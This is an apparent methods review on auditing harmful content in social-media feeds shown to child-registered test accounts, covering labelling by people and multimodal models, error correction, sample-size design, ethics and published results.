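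Training seems to help annotators agree. Zhou and colleagues report a kappa above 0.90 between their three annotators, who tested the categories on 200 videos, trained for four hours on 100 labelled examples and met weekly to discuss hard cases. However, they calculated this figure on the 1,755 videos in their harmful set, so it seems to measure agreement on the type of harm. That is easier than deciding whether a random video from a feed is harmful.

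The rule for combining judgements can matter as much as the choice of annotators. Xue, Nishimine and colleagues counted a label if at least one coder had given it, and found that 36% of videos clearly intended for children were unsafe. They used this rule for both the "child-directed" and "unsafe" labels, so adding coders could only increase the number of videos with each label. If ten coders each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless videos, independently of one another, about 18% of the harmless videos would be flagged. A majority vote or a discussion among coders would be a sounder basis for an exposure rate.

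### How well models label

Labelling by hand is slow. Each of Saffari and Pierri's annotators spent about five days labelling 100 of the 300 reference videos, and the whole collection held nearly 37,000. Many auditors now use multimodal language models, which accept images, and sometimes sound and video, as well as text. Saffari and Pierri paid about $50 for one of these models to label a sample of more than 5,000 videos twice, once in each of two formats.

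Before doing this they compared four models with the reference labels: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-32B, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large 3. They tried three kinds of input, though only Gemini and Qwen could take whole videos. Gemini did best:

| What Gemini received | Kappa with the reference labels |
|---|---|
| Caption and transcript of the speech | 0.17 |
| The whole video, without the caption | 0.38 |
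| Eight still frames, caption and transcript | 0.42 |

No other model reached 0.30 with any input. The text-only result casts doubt on audits that classify videos by their captions, as Xue, Corso and colleagues did for most of their pilot. It is less clear that still frames work better than video, because the model also had the caption in only one of the two tests.

With the best input, Gemini found 52 of the 100 harmful videos it labelled and wrongly flagged 24 of the 190 harmless ones. It was right 75% of the time overall, but a labeller who called every video harmless would be right 66% of the time, with a kappa of zero. Gemini was even worse at naming the harm, as its main category matched the annotators' in only 15 of the 52 videos it correctly flagged. Many of the mix-ups were between neighbouring categories, such as dangerous challenges and graphic content. Saffari and Pierri put those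 two in different tiers, so their split between banned and adults-only content is less certain than their overall rates.

*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested three AI judges on 32,592 AI-generated clips with sound, and all three agreed on only 62% of them. People who inspected the errors found that the judges had missed harmful text and symbols in the picture, as well as harm that came from sound and picture together. A dance clip with a voice-over praising starvation is an obvious example of this combined harm for an audit of children's feeds. A model shown only eight frames of a one-minute video can also miss a caption that appears for two seconds.

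Zhou and colleagues tested general models on 350 videos, half of them harmful. Claude Opus 4.1 found 31% of the harmful videos and GPT-4 Turbo found 17%. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 3,160 labelled examples. It found 92% of the harmful videos and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the harmless ones. Newer general models may well do better, but an auditor still has to check the exact model, prompt and input on videos from the audit itself, and again after every model update.

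Xue, Nishimine and colleagues found that unsafe videos tended to be darker and less colourful, with fewer happy faces, but many concert videos are also dark and less colourful. Auditors could use these features to choose which videos a person should look at first, but they shouldn't label videos by appearance alone.

Safety filters also stop models from labelling some videos. Gemini's filter blocked about 1.1% of Saffari and Pierri's sample. The researchers could link some of the blocked videos to a search category. These made up about 4.8% of the videos from searches for nudity and 2.6% of those from searches for sexually suggestive content, but almost none of those from searches for gambling. Counting every blocked or unreadable answer as harmful, or every one as harmless, moved the main rates by at most three percentage points. The effect could be much larger for rare, explicit content.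 None of the searches concerned suicide or self-harm, so the share of such videos that the filter would block is unknown. The simplest solution is to have a trained person label every blocked video.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If a model flags 30% of a feed, the true share of harmful videos is probably not 30%. Two numbers describe the model's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful videos that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless videos that it leaves alone. The flagged videos are a mixture of hits and false alarms:

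flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a model flags 30% of videos with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.85, the true rate of harmful videos is 0.15/0.55, or 27%. In 1,000 videos, the model would flag 191 of the 273 harmful ones and 109 of the 727 harmless ones. If the specificity were 0.95, the true rate would be 0.25/0.65, or 38%. A flagged rate of 30% can be too high or too low, depending on whether false alarms outnumber misses.

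On Saffari and Pierri's reference sample, their model had a sensitivity of 0.52 and a specificity of 0.87. It flagged about 30% of all the videos, and correcting for its errors raises that to 43%. But for half of the twelve combinations of country and age, the model flagged fewer than 13% of the videos in the feed before a search. This is below its false-positive rate on the reference sample, so the same correction would give a negative number. Either the model had a lower false-positive rate on those feeds or the samples were too small, and there is no way to tell which without more human labels.

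Saffari and Pierri used a different correction, which multiplies the flagged rate by precision divided by recall. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged videos that are truly harmful. The result is exact for the reference sample, but precision falls when harm becomes rarer, even if the model is just as good. Their multiplier for French is 1.5, so if a feed had no harmful videos but the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, the corrected rate would be 15%. The multiplier was also estimated from about twenty harmful French videos. Saffari and Pierri rightly present the corrected rates only as a caveat.

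A corrected rate needs a wide margin of error, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, describes a way to calculate this margin. The researchers redrew their sample at random, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity from their plausible ranges, and applied the formula. They did this 10,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of results. In a TikTok audit, the auditor should redraw whole accounts rather than individual videos, because the videos in one feed are related. For the 43% above, a rough calculation gives a range of about 30% to 60%, before allowing for differences between accounts.

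Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the margin grows quickly when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. Fiedler also shows that using one set of error rates for two groups can reverse the estimated difference between them, which matters for any audit that compares children with adults. In the following invented example, the harm in the child's feed is subtler, so the model detects only half of it. Specificity is 0.90 for both feeds.

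| | Child's feed | Adult's feed |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 25% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Flagged rate | 20% | 24% |
| Corrected with a shared sensitivity of 0.65 | 18% | 25% |

The child's feed is worse, but the platform appears to be protecting children whether the auditor uses the flagged rates or applies the same correction to both age groups. The auditor needs enough reference labels to estimate the errors separately for each group.

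### When the harm is rare

False alarms distort results most when harm is rare, because there are so many harmless videos to misclassify. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain the problem from daily practice at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. If 100 of 100,000 videos are harmful, a model that finds 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 90 correct flags and about 100 false alarms. More than half of the flagged videos are then harmless, and the share of videos flagged is nearly twice the share that is harmful. At the false-alarm rate from Saffari and Pierri's test, the model would produce more than 12,000 false alarms.

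The correction can't fix such a result because it would require knowing the specificity almost exactly. Even with no mistakes on 190 harmless reference videos, the false-alarm rate could still be 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,000 harmless videos with no mistakes.

The Douyin and Kwai figures show how much this matters. Zhou and colleagues' model flagged 6.11% of the videos in ordinary feeds, and correcting for its error rates on the test set lowers that to about 3%. In a separate comparison of the two platforms, it flagged 2.65% of videos on Douyin. That is below its false-alarm rate of 3.43% on the test set, so the same correction would give a negative rate. The model also flagged none of 5,863 videos from Douyin's restricted mode for young people, where a false-alarm rate of 3.43% would have produced about 200 flags. Its false-alarm rate clearly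 varies between feeds, and it may have been lower in ordinary feeds than on the test set. The true share of harmful videos in ordinary feeds is therefore uncertain, and human labels from those feeds would have settled it.

Having people check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged videos is usually better. Suppose a model flags 300 of 5,000 videos and annotators confirm that 180 of them are harmful. The annotators also check a random 300 of the 4,700 unflagged videos and find six harmful ones. That is 2%, which suggests the model missed about 94 harmful videos. The estimated total is 274 harmful videos out of 5,000, or 5.5%, and it doesn't depend on error rates from another sample. Dobi and colleagues use a related method, in which they sample more of the items that look risky and then weight the results to correct for the imbalance. The oversampling raised the share of violating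 items in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

For the rarest harms, the auditor can narrow the search before correcting the count. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for harm to pregnant women in police reports of car crashes, and considered a corrected count meaningless at a prevalence of around one in a thousand. It applied the correction only to reports picked out by a first filter, 78% of which were real cases. This method leaves out any cases the filter misses, so an auditor looking for suicide instructions might report a minimum number of confirmed videos instead of a rate.

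### Protecting annotators and handling illegal material

People still have to watch the worst videos to label them. Zhou and colleagues told their annotators in advance what they would see and let them stop at any time without penalty. The team also limited sessions to two hours with compulsory breaks, held debriefs after difficult cases and gave annotators access to counselling. Annotators for *HarmVideoBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand harmful videos, could pause, skip a video or pass it to someone else. Saffari and Pierri briefed their annotators and let them set their own pace, but the annotators were unpaid graduate students recruited among colleagues, so they may have found it hard to say no.

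Dobi and colleagues point out that letting a model label most of the videos spares people some of this. But the videos left for human reviewers may be the most distressing ones, so the reviewers may need shorter sessions. The auditor should also record every skipped video as unlabelled. If annotators skip the worst material and the auditor counts it as harmless, the platform will look safer than it is.

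Auditors need a plan for illegal material before they start collecting data. When Zhou and colleagues' annotators suspected that a video was illegal, they stopped labelling it, isolated it under restricted access and reported it through the platform's official channel. The team excluded such videos from the dataset it planned to share. An audit that automatically downloads whole feeds may store an illegal video before anyone has seen it. Possessing sexual abuse images of children is a crime in many countries, and a research purpose may be no defence. The auditor should get legal advice first, and arrange a way to report to the police or a national hotline as well as to the platform.

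The same caution applies to copies, because sending a suspect video to a commercial model or sharing it with a colleague for a second opinion creates another copy. Saffari and Pierri plan to publish video identifiers and the model's labels, but not the videos. Others can then check much of the work without redistributing the material, although they won't be able to view anything TikTok has since removed.

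## Building and running test accounts

Auditors use test accounts to see what a feed looks like to a user who behaves in a certain way, without exposing a real child to the content. Creating an account takes minutes, but small choices in the set-up can change the results a great deal. Auditors should record each choice in the audit plan so that other people can repeat the work.

### Setting up the account

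The auditor first chooses a persona, which sets the account's age, sex, location and interests. Most audits give each account a single interest, which is simple but unrealistic. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, which used 68 accounts, shows how much a second interest can matter. One group of accounts began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on a contested topic, such as vaccines or climate change. Cooking soon dominated their feeds, and videos on most of the contested topics almost disappeared. Accounts in another group began with only a contested topic, but still watched cooking videos whenever they came up. Over 15 days, the eight accounts interested in climate change saw six videos about it between them, while the eight interested in US politics saw 5,117. If an auditor gave a persona interests in both extreme diets and cooking, the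 diet videos might disappear in the same way.

The stated age is usually the date of birth entered at sign-up. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, compared the advertising that TikTok showed to minors and adults, and gave the platform no other sign of age. The minors' accounts were set to 16 or 17 and the adults' to 20 or 21, so the two groups differed in legal status but belonged to the same generation. Comparing a 13-year-old with a 40-year-old would mix the effect of child protection with differences in taste between age groups. Registering a child's account can also be difficult, and *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) reports a particular problem with YouTube's requirements for under-16s. An auditor who has to use an older age should state this in the results.

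Setting a test account's location involves its language settings as well as its internet connection. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used machines physically in the country and set the browser's language to Kyrgyz. Other auditors connect through a proxy server, an intermediary computer in the country being studied. Mosnar and colleagues found that some of their proxies were not in the country the provider had stated, so proxy locations are worth checking before the audit begins.

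The choice of device affects what the auditor can test. Most audits use a platform's website because it is easier to automate, but Kaplan and colleagues point out that about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, and that the website long lacked many of the app's features. They ran the Android app on simulated phones. Before each experiment they cleared the app's data so that an earlier account's history would not affect a new account's feed. They also skipped TikTok's question about interests and refused it access to the phone's contacts, since either would have given the system information they had not planned to provide. Searches on Instagram's website mainly return profiles instead of posts, so *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* tested searching only on TikTok and YouTube.

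### Deciding how the account reacts

KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) is a practical manual from the Slovak institute behind three of these TikTok audits. It divides an audit into a login phase, a seeding phase and a main phase. During seeding, the account searches for its topic and watches matching videos, typically 25. In the main phase, it opens the recommended feed and applies a fixed rule to every video. Seeding saves time, but searching itself exposes the account to content, so an audit of what a child sees unprompted should skip seeding.

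In the personalisation-drift audit, the accounts watched matching videos to the end, liked and saved them, and skipped the rest. They also skipped every livestream and any video longer than five minutes, so the results don't cover users who watch those.

A test account needs a way to decide whether a video matches its topic. Earlier audits often used lists of hashtags. The KInIT system gives a language model the video's description and sometimes a transcript. The decision must take no more than a few seconds, because a longer pause counts as interest. In the personalisation-drift audit, the chosen model identified the topic correctly in 95% to 98% of test videos. The researchers had found these videos by searching for phrases such as "proof earth is flat", so the topic was probably clearer in them than in most videos in a feed.

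The model could not process the pictures either. *PersonaAct* (2026) criticises text-based agents for this limitation and trains agents to react to video frames and sound. A text-based agent would probably skip a silent video that shows an extremely thin body under a vague caption.

The auditor should avoid using the same model both to steer the account and to count the harmful videos. If the model fails to recognise a diet video, the account skips it, which signals a lack of interest in dieting, and the count also misses it. Both effects make the feed look safer. After the audit, Solarova and colleagues relabelled their videos with a different model, which could examine frames from each video.

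Liking and saving every matching video is also a stronger signal than most children would send. One solution is to run a passive version of each persona, which only scrolls, alongside an active one, as Xue, Corso and colleagues did in their TikTok pilot.

Sessions can run for a fixed time or a fixed number of videos. Solarova and colleagues ran each account for an hour a day over ten days, which is close to the average daily use of TikTok. The adult fitness account went through 2,341 videos and the matching minor's account only 876, largely because the adult's videos were much shorter. Timed sessions resemble real use, but they give some accounts far more chances to signal an interest. Kaplan and colleagues used 200 videos per phase, which makes feeds easier to compare but doesn't show how many videos a child would see in an evening. An auditor who uses timed sessions can get some of both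 advantages by also comparing the accounts after the same number of videos.

The auditor also has to decide whether to reuse accounts. *Empire Amplifier* used each account only once so that one test could not influence the next. An audit of drift has to reuse accounts so that they build up a history.

### Control accounts and noise

Each test account needs a control account for comparison. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran each pair at the same time on the same computer. One account might like certain posts, while its control scrolled through the same number of posts and looked at each for the same length of time. They repeated most tests about 20 times.

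Even two accounts that do the same thing will see different videos, because recommender systems include some randomness. The auditor should therefore run some identical pairs and measure how much their feeds differ. If the share of harmful videos typically differs by six percentage points between two identical 13-year-old accounts, then a gap of five points between one 13-year-old account and one adult account is weak evidence that age affects the feed.

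Small early differences between accounts can also grow as each account builds up its own history. Kaplan and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing copies of one trained account, which TikTok treated as indistinguishable. They also used two kinds of baseline account, one that had skipped 200 videos and one that was new. Comparing these two shows what changes just because an account has been used for a while.

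### Keeping records and checking them

The log should include every video in the order shown, including skipped ones. KInIT records each video's identifier, author, description and length, the model's decision, and the times at which the account started watching, stopped, liked or skipped. It stores these with the account's stated date of birth, sex, country and interest. It also takes a screenshot every second so the auditor can replay what was on the screen. The screenshots help the auditor identify advertising, because some labels that users see are missing from a video's text data. The auditor's plan for handling illegal material has to cover the screenshots too.

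Someone should check the runs every day. An account may appear to be working while a pop-up covers the feed or a changed button stops its likes from registering. The auditor should also keep a list of failed sessions and lost accounts, broken down by group. If a platform closed more child accounts than adult ones, the remaining accounts in the two groups might no longer be comparable.

Finally, the auditor should check whether the platform recorded what the account did. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, users can ask a company for the data it holds about them, and auditors can do the same for their test accounts. Ideally, they should request the data during a small pilot, while they can still change the method, and again at the end of the audit.

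### Repeating an earlier TikTok audit

Mosnar and colleagues set out to repeat Boeker and Urman's audit and parts of two later TikTok studies to see whether the findings still held. This took about nine person-months over five months. Parts of the code for Boeker and Urman's audit were missing, and the link to the code for one of the later studies no longer worked. The published descriptions left out details such as how long accounts had watched videos in some tests. The team also found that in some set-ups, accounts had watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of other videos, which could have trained the feed in the wrong direction.

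About one in twenty items on TikTok was now a livestream and one in four was an advert, far more than in the original studies. TikTok's web pages also changed structure several times during the work, and each change could break the software.

In January and February 2025, the team ran 17 scenarios, each with an active account and a control. The accounts scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. In one scenario both accounts behaved identically, to measure the noise. Their feeds were about 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in the earlier study. The team measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of hashtags two videos share by the number of different hashtags they have between them. If two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two, they are 20% similar.

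The drop suggests that TikTok's feeds have become more varied, though differences in method may explain part of it. The new noise level is also uncertain. In their location test, Mosnar and colleagues report a similarity of 25% to 38% between control accounts that were all in the US and behaved the same way. An auditor can't treat a large difference between two feeds as evidence of personalisation without knowing how much the feeds of identical accounts would differ.

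In the new audit, watching had replaced following as the strongest signal. Playing part of a video had little effect, and playing a video twice had only slightly more effect than playing it once. Playing it four times had a strong effect. However, the ranking of signals depended on how the team measured personalisation.

One measure was the average number of plays, which should fall as a feed becomes more personal and includes more niche videos. Among accounts that liked videos or followed creators at random, average plays fell by 67% between the first and last 125 videos, compared with 18% for their controls. Among accounts that watched random videos for longer, average plays fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for their controls. By this measure, liking and following personalised the feed, and watching for longer seemed to do the reverse. The second measure was whether videos in the active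 and control feeds shared a hashtag. Only watching for longer made the two feeds less alike, and the change was about one or two points. The conclusion that watching is the strongest signal therefore relies on small differences between a few accounts.

An auditor could also accurately describe the effect of location as either enormous or moderate, depending on the similarity measure. By the Jaccard index, feeds in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as feeds within the US. A more lenient measure, which counted two videos as a match if they shared any hashtag or part of one, gave similarities of 80% to 90% within the US and around 65% across most countries.

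The team then requested the accounts' data from TikTok. The watch histories matched the logs almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used on the website, while actions taken in the mobile app did appear. The audit therefore can't properly compare likes and follows with watching. Solarova and colleagues also used the website, but their accounts watched every video they liked, so they sent at least one signal that TikTok records.

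TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. The list of scenarios implies about 42 accounts, so TikTok may have banned nearly half of them. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team had to give up there. The misplaced proxies may have been one cause of the bans. Losing accounts can also distort results. The account in Germany could not complete all its sessions, which may be why its feed looked unusually similar to the American ones.

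The team repeated some scenarios with new accounts within weeks and found no significant difference in the results, but several findings had changed since 2021. It is hard to say how much of this is due to changes in TikTok's algorithm, its content or the audit method, because the original studies did not publish the videos their accounts had seen.

### Language-model agents as test users

In most audits, accounts with different profiles also behave differently. If a teenage account watches dance videos and an adult account watches the news, a difference between their feeds could come from age or from behaviour. Morosini and colleagues separated the two on X by using a language model, GPT-4o, to act as the user.

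The researchers created 14 personas by combining census data on age, sex, race, education and location with political types from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The model received a description of the persona and one post at a time, and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers planned to have 80 accounts for each persona, divided at random into four groups of 20. One group kept the persona's own profile. In each of the others, they changed one attribute that X could see or infer: the date of birth, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location of the connection.

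This adds up to 1,120 accounts, the number in the paper's summary, but according to its appendix only 826 of them ran, or about 15 per group, because of problems with verification at sign-up. They were active for an average of 13 days in November 2024, just after the US presidential election. How long they stayed active did not differ significantly between the groups, so lost accounts probably did not bias the comparison.

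The effect of changing one attribute is:

τ(p, k) = E[Y | C = k, πₚ] − E[Y | C = 0, πₚ]

Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is its expected value, which the auditor estimates by averaging over accounts. C is the version of the profile, where 0 is the original and k has one change. πₚ is the behaviour rule of persona p, which is the same on both sides.

Suppose the persona is a 35-year-old woman in Ohio. The original accounts state her age as 35 and the changed accounts state it as 70, but the model reacts to posts as the 35-year-old in both groups. If toxic posts make up 5% of what the original accounts are shown and 6% of what the changed accounts are shown, the estimated effect of the stated age is one percentage point. The accounts' actions may still differ between the groups, even though the rule for reacting to posts is the same, because the groups see different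 posts. An auditor could use the same formula to compare stated ages of 13 and 18.

In their main analysis, Morosini and colleagues defined Y as the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds. When they averaged over all the personas, changing age, gender or location had little consistent effect. Only two of 18 results were statistically significant, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. The effects for individual personas often pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled out, so an audit with a single persona could find an effect that is absent or reversed for other users. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory because each group was small.

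The method does not require the model to imitate a person perfectly. If GPT-4o engages too much with angry posts, it does so in both groups, and much of the error cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other. But the bias may still affect the overall level of harmful content. The agents opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6% and followed an author only 13 times in more than 243,000 decisions. Few people probably use X like this. The study found that toxic posts were 39% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but this figure might differ for real users.

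The auditor also has to check that the attribute really changed. The researchers could set a connection's location only by state, and one persona's old and new locations were both in California, so X may have detected no difference.

### How many accounts are enough

An audit can collect thousands of videos and still provide little information, because videos in the same feed tend to be alike. Once a recommender has shown an account some harmful videos, it may well show it more. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the within-account correlation, ρ. A value of 0 means videos from one account are no more alike than videos from different accounts, and 1 means every video in a feed has the same label.

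With m videos per account, the design effect shows how much larger the variance is than it would be if all the videos were independent:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose an auditor runs three accounts, each account is shown 500 videos, and a quarter of the videos are harmful. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26. The 1,500 videos carry as much information as 1,500/26, or about 58, independent ones. An auditor who ignored clustering would calculate a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With 58 independent videos, the margin is about 11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 36%.

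A correlation of 0.05 may sound negligible. At an average rate of 25%, however, it means that the underlying rates of individual accounts typically differ from the average by about ten points. With only three accounts, one unusual feed can shift the result considerably. Collecting more videos from the same accounts hardly helps:

| Accounts | Videos per account | Total videos | Equivalent independent videos | Margin of error |
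|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 58 | 11 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 59 | 11 points |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 435 | 4 points |
| 30 | 500 | 15,000 | 578 | 3.5 points |

For the same amount of labelling, 30 accounts with 50 videos each are far more informative than three with 500 each. But 50 videos may not be enough for the feed to adapt to an interest, so an audit of drift needs both many accounts and long sessions.

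With three accounts, even the 11-point margin is too narrow. It is correct only if the auditor already knows ρ, but in practice the auditor has to estimate the variation between accounts from the accounts themselves, and three are far too few for that. The standard correction for so few accounts widens the margin to about 25 points, which would put the true rate anywhere between zero and 50%. Methods that calculate "clustered" intervals automatically are also unreliable with few accounts, and often produce intervals that are too narrow. An auditor with so few accounts should show each account's rate separately and avoid claiming much precision.

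Several published audits have this problem. Solarova and colleagues collected 7,095 videos from only six accounts, one for each combination of age and interest, and their significance tests treated the adverts as independent. If the correlation between videos from the same account (ρ) were 0.05, six accounts could never provide more information than 120 independent videos, however long they ran. Clustering alone is unlikely to explain their main result, which involves differences of more than 80 percentage points, but the tests are a poor guide to their smaller differences. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* also used one account for each combination of age and behaviour on TikTok and YouTube. This design cannot separate the effect of age from the peculiarities of individual accounts.

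An auditor can use a pilot to estimate how many accounts are needed. In the example above, with 500 videos per account, an auditor would need about 16 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two groups, and just over 60 in each group for a difference of 5 points. Morosini and colleagues handled repeated observations better than most, because they allowed for clustering by account when they estimated the effects of age, gender and location.

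### Terms of service and ethics

Platforms often forbid fake accounts, automated use or automatic data collection, and auditors disagree about what this means for research. Boeker and Urman argued that their study did not break TikTok's terms because, at the time, the terms banned automatic data collection only for commercial purposes. Mosnar and colleagues accept that their accounts may have broken the terms, but argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits this for research on systemic risks.

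That is a generous reading of the law. The article requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data, and it does not mention fake accounts. It also concerns risks in the EU, but the personalisation-drift audit relied on it for accounts located in the US. Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic and refer to Sandvig v. Barr, an American court case about whether breaking a website's terms is a crime under federal computer-fraud law. Even if breaking the terms is not a crime, a platform could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. An auditor should get legal advice for each country involved and not assume that a university's ethics approval settles the legal question.

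If a platform blocks the accounts, the auditor should record the loss and ask for permission to continue, rather than try to get around the block. Mosnar and colleagues argue that platforms should offer a way to exempt legitimate research accounts from bans. Morosini and colleagues suggest that regulators could run standard sets of test accounts, or that platforms could test changes on artificial users before releasing them. Either would avoid some of the legal uncertainty, though a platform that knows which accounts are tests could treat them differently.

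Test accounts also affect other people. Each view or like may slightly increase a video's popularity, which is a particular concern if the video promotes self-harm. Mosnar and colleagues kept the number of accounts low, concentrated on popular videos, and undid their likes and follows where they could. The agents on X never posted anything. An account registered as a child should not write to anyone either, and the auditor needs a plan in case an adult stranger contacts the account.

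A reliable comparison may need dozens of accounts, which conflicts with these precautions. One compromise is to use passive accounts, which leave no likes or follows. Another is to calculate the smallest number of accounts that could answer the question, and to drop the question if even that number would be too intrusive.

Ethics reviews vary widely. Boeker and Urman's university exempted their study from review. For the personalisation-drift audit, researchers held four workshops with ethics and legal experts and identified 36 possible risks, including collecting personal data about video creators. They limited this collection by not storing creators' names. Some creators may be children, so an auditor of young people's feeds should also restrict who can see the recordings and decide in advance when to delete them.

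## What accounts registered as children have been shown

Researchers and campaign groups have found harmful videos in the feeds of accounts registered as children on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. They disagree about how common such videos are and whether children see more of them than adults do. Most audits used between six and forty accounts, so some of the striking figures are based on a single feed.

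### The unprompted feed

*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* compared accounts registered as 13-year-olds with accounts registered as 18-year-olds. The journal version, published in March 2026, used two accounts for each combination of platform, age and behaviour, or 20 in total. Each account went through 300 short videos, watching each for about 20 seconds and skipping any that were not in English. The accounts never liked, commented or followed. Human annotators labelled the videos using a list of harms merged from the three platforms' rules.

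Some accounts only scrolled. Others, on TikTok and YouTube, scrolled through three blocks of 100 videos, searching for everyday terms such as "football" after the first block and riskier terms after the second. The table shows the share of videos in the feed that the annotators judged harmful.

| Platform and behaviour | Age 13 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, scrolling only | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Instagram, scrolling only | 14.2% | 8.2% |
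| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| YouTube, with searches | 8.0% | 8.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a total of 3,000 videos, but 20 accounts with 300 videos each make 6,000, and the percentages are consistent only with 6,000.

The widest gap is on YouTube, where the child accounts saw almost twice as much harmful content as the adult ones. YouTube asks a parent to choose content restrictions for a child under 16. To simulate a child with little oversight, the researchers chose the loosest option, which gives a child nearly the same access as an adult, so the 15% figure does not describe children whose parents chose a stricter setting. The loose setting could explain why the child accounts were no better protected than the adult ones, but not why they saw more harmful content.

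The accounts that later searched saw their first 100 videos by scrolling alone, so up to that point they can be compared with the accounts that only scrolled. On YouTube, 7% of these first videos were harmful, for accounts of both ages. Among accounts registered as 13-year-olds, the pair that only scrolled had a rate of 15% over 300 videos, while the pair that later searched had a rate of 7% over its first 100.

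The 6.8-point gap could be due to chance. Even if the within-account correlation were only 0.01, the margin of error would be about 7 points, and allowing for having only two accounts in each group would widen it. The direction of the gap is more consistent than its size, since the 13-year-old accounts had the higher rate in four of the five comparisons. But if age made no difference, they would still have the higher rate in at least four of the five about 19% of the time.

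The paper also reports that 13-year-old accounts usually saw their first harmful video sooner than 18-year-old accounts. On YouTube, the accounts that only scrolled took an average of 3 minutes 6 seconds at age 13 and 3 minutes 31 seconds at age 18, a difference of about one video. On TikTok the gap was much larger, with averages of 3:49 at age 13 and 8:10 at age 18. But the 18-year-old TikTok accounts in the search group took only 4:31, slightly less than the 13-year-olds in that group. The paper discusses the search group's times as though searching had affected them, but these accounts had not yet searched for anything. The two pairs of 18-year-old TikTok accounts had therefore been doing the same thing, yet their times differed by almost as much as those of the 13- and 18-year-olds that only scrolled.

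Most of the harm was mild, probably milder than people imagine when they hear that 15% of a child's YouTube feed was harmful. The low-severity videos included stand-up comedy about politics and parodies that mocked controversial figures. The annotators rated at most eight of the 6,000 videos as highly severe, such as one in which a drunk driver showed off. Five of the eight were shown to 13-year-old accounts and three to 18-year-old accounts.

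Saffari and Pierri found far more harmful content on TikTok. Their model flagged 24% to 28% of the videos shown to 13-year-old accounts that only scrolled. The audit covered 36,971 videos and 36 accounts, three for each combination of country and age. Labelling might explain the difference between the two studies, since the other study relied on people, while Saffari and Pierri used a model whose rates rose by 3 to 12 percentage points when it received whole videos instead of still frames. The accounts also behaved differently, as Saffari and Pierri's left every video within about a second and the other study's stayed for 20 seconds. Language does not explain the difference, because the model also flagged 20% to 32% of the English-language videos in the three countries.

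In Saffari and Pierri's scrolling test, the share of harmful videos often depended more on an account's country than on its registered age, so a finding from one country is weak evidence about children in another. Accounts registered as 19-year-olds in Italy had the highest rate, 48.6%, compared with about 23% for the same age in France. Sexually suggestive videos accounted for most of Italy's lead. Among videos shown in Italy, 19% of those that also appeared in French or Swedish feeds were harmful, no higher than elsewhere, compared with 42% of those that appeared only in Italian feeds. The researchers could not tell whether Italian users post more of this material or TikTok moderates it less.

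Saffari and Pierri suggest reading their results as an upper bound on what TikTok can serve to accounts that follow simple rules of behaviour. That seems doubtful for the scrolling test, because an account that skips everything gives the system almost no information about what the user likes. A child who lingers on harmful videos could well see more of them.

### Whether younger accounts see more harm

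Saffari and Pierri recorded the scrolling feed twice, around New Year 2026 and in April, each time just before a round of searches. The table compares their youngest and oldest accounts.

| Country | New Year, age 13 | New Year, age 40 | April, age 13 | April, age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 24.5% | 22.6% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Italy | 27.9% | 37.2% | 44.2% | 7.5% |
| Sweden | 23.7% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 11.1% |

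In Italy, the adult accounts had a higher rate of harmful content than the 13-year-old accounts at New Year. By April, the 13-year-old accounts had a rate almost six times that of the adult accounts. In France, the two age groups had similar rates at New Year, but in April the adult accounts' rate was more than twice that of the children's accounts. An auditor who collected data only at New Year could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who collected it only in April.

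Each April figure comes from about 100 labelled videos, so some of the change may be chance. Chance is not the obvious explanation for the large reversal in Italy, where the reported ranges are 34% to 58% for the child accounts and 1% to 14% for the adult accounts. TikTok's system or the popular content may have changed, or the accounts' histories may have led to different recommendations. Three accounts per group are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

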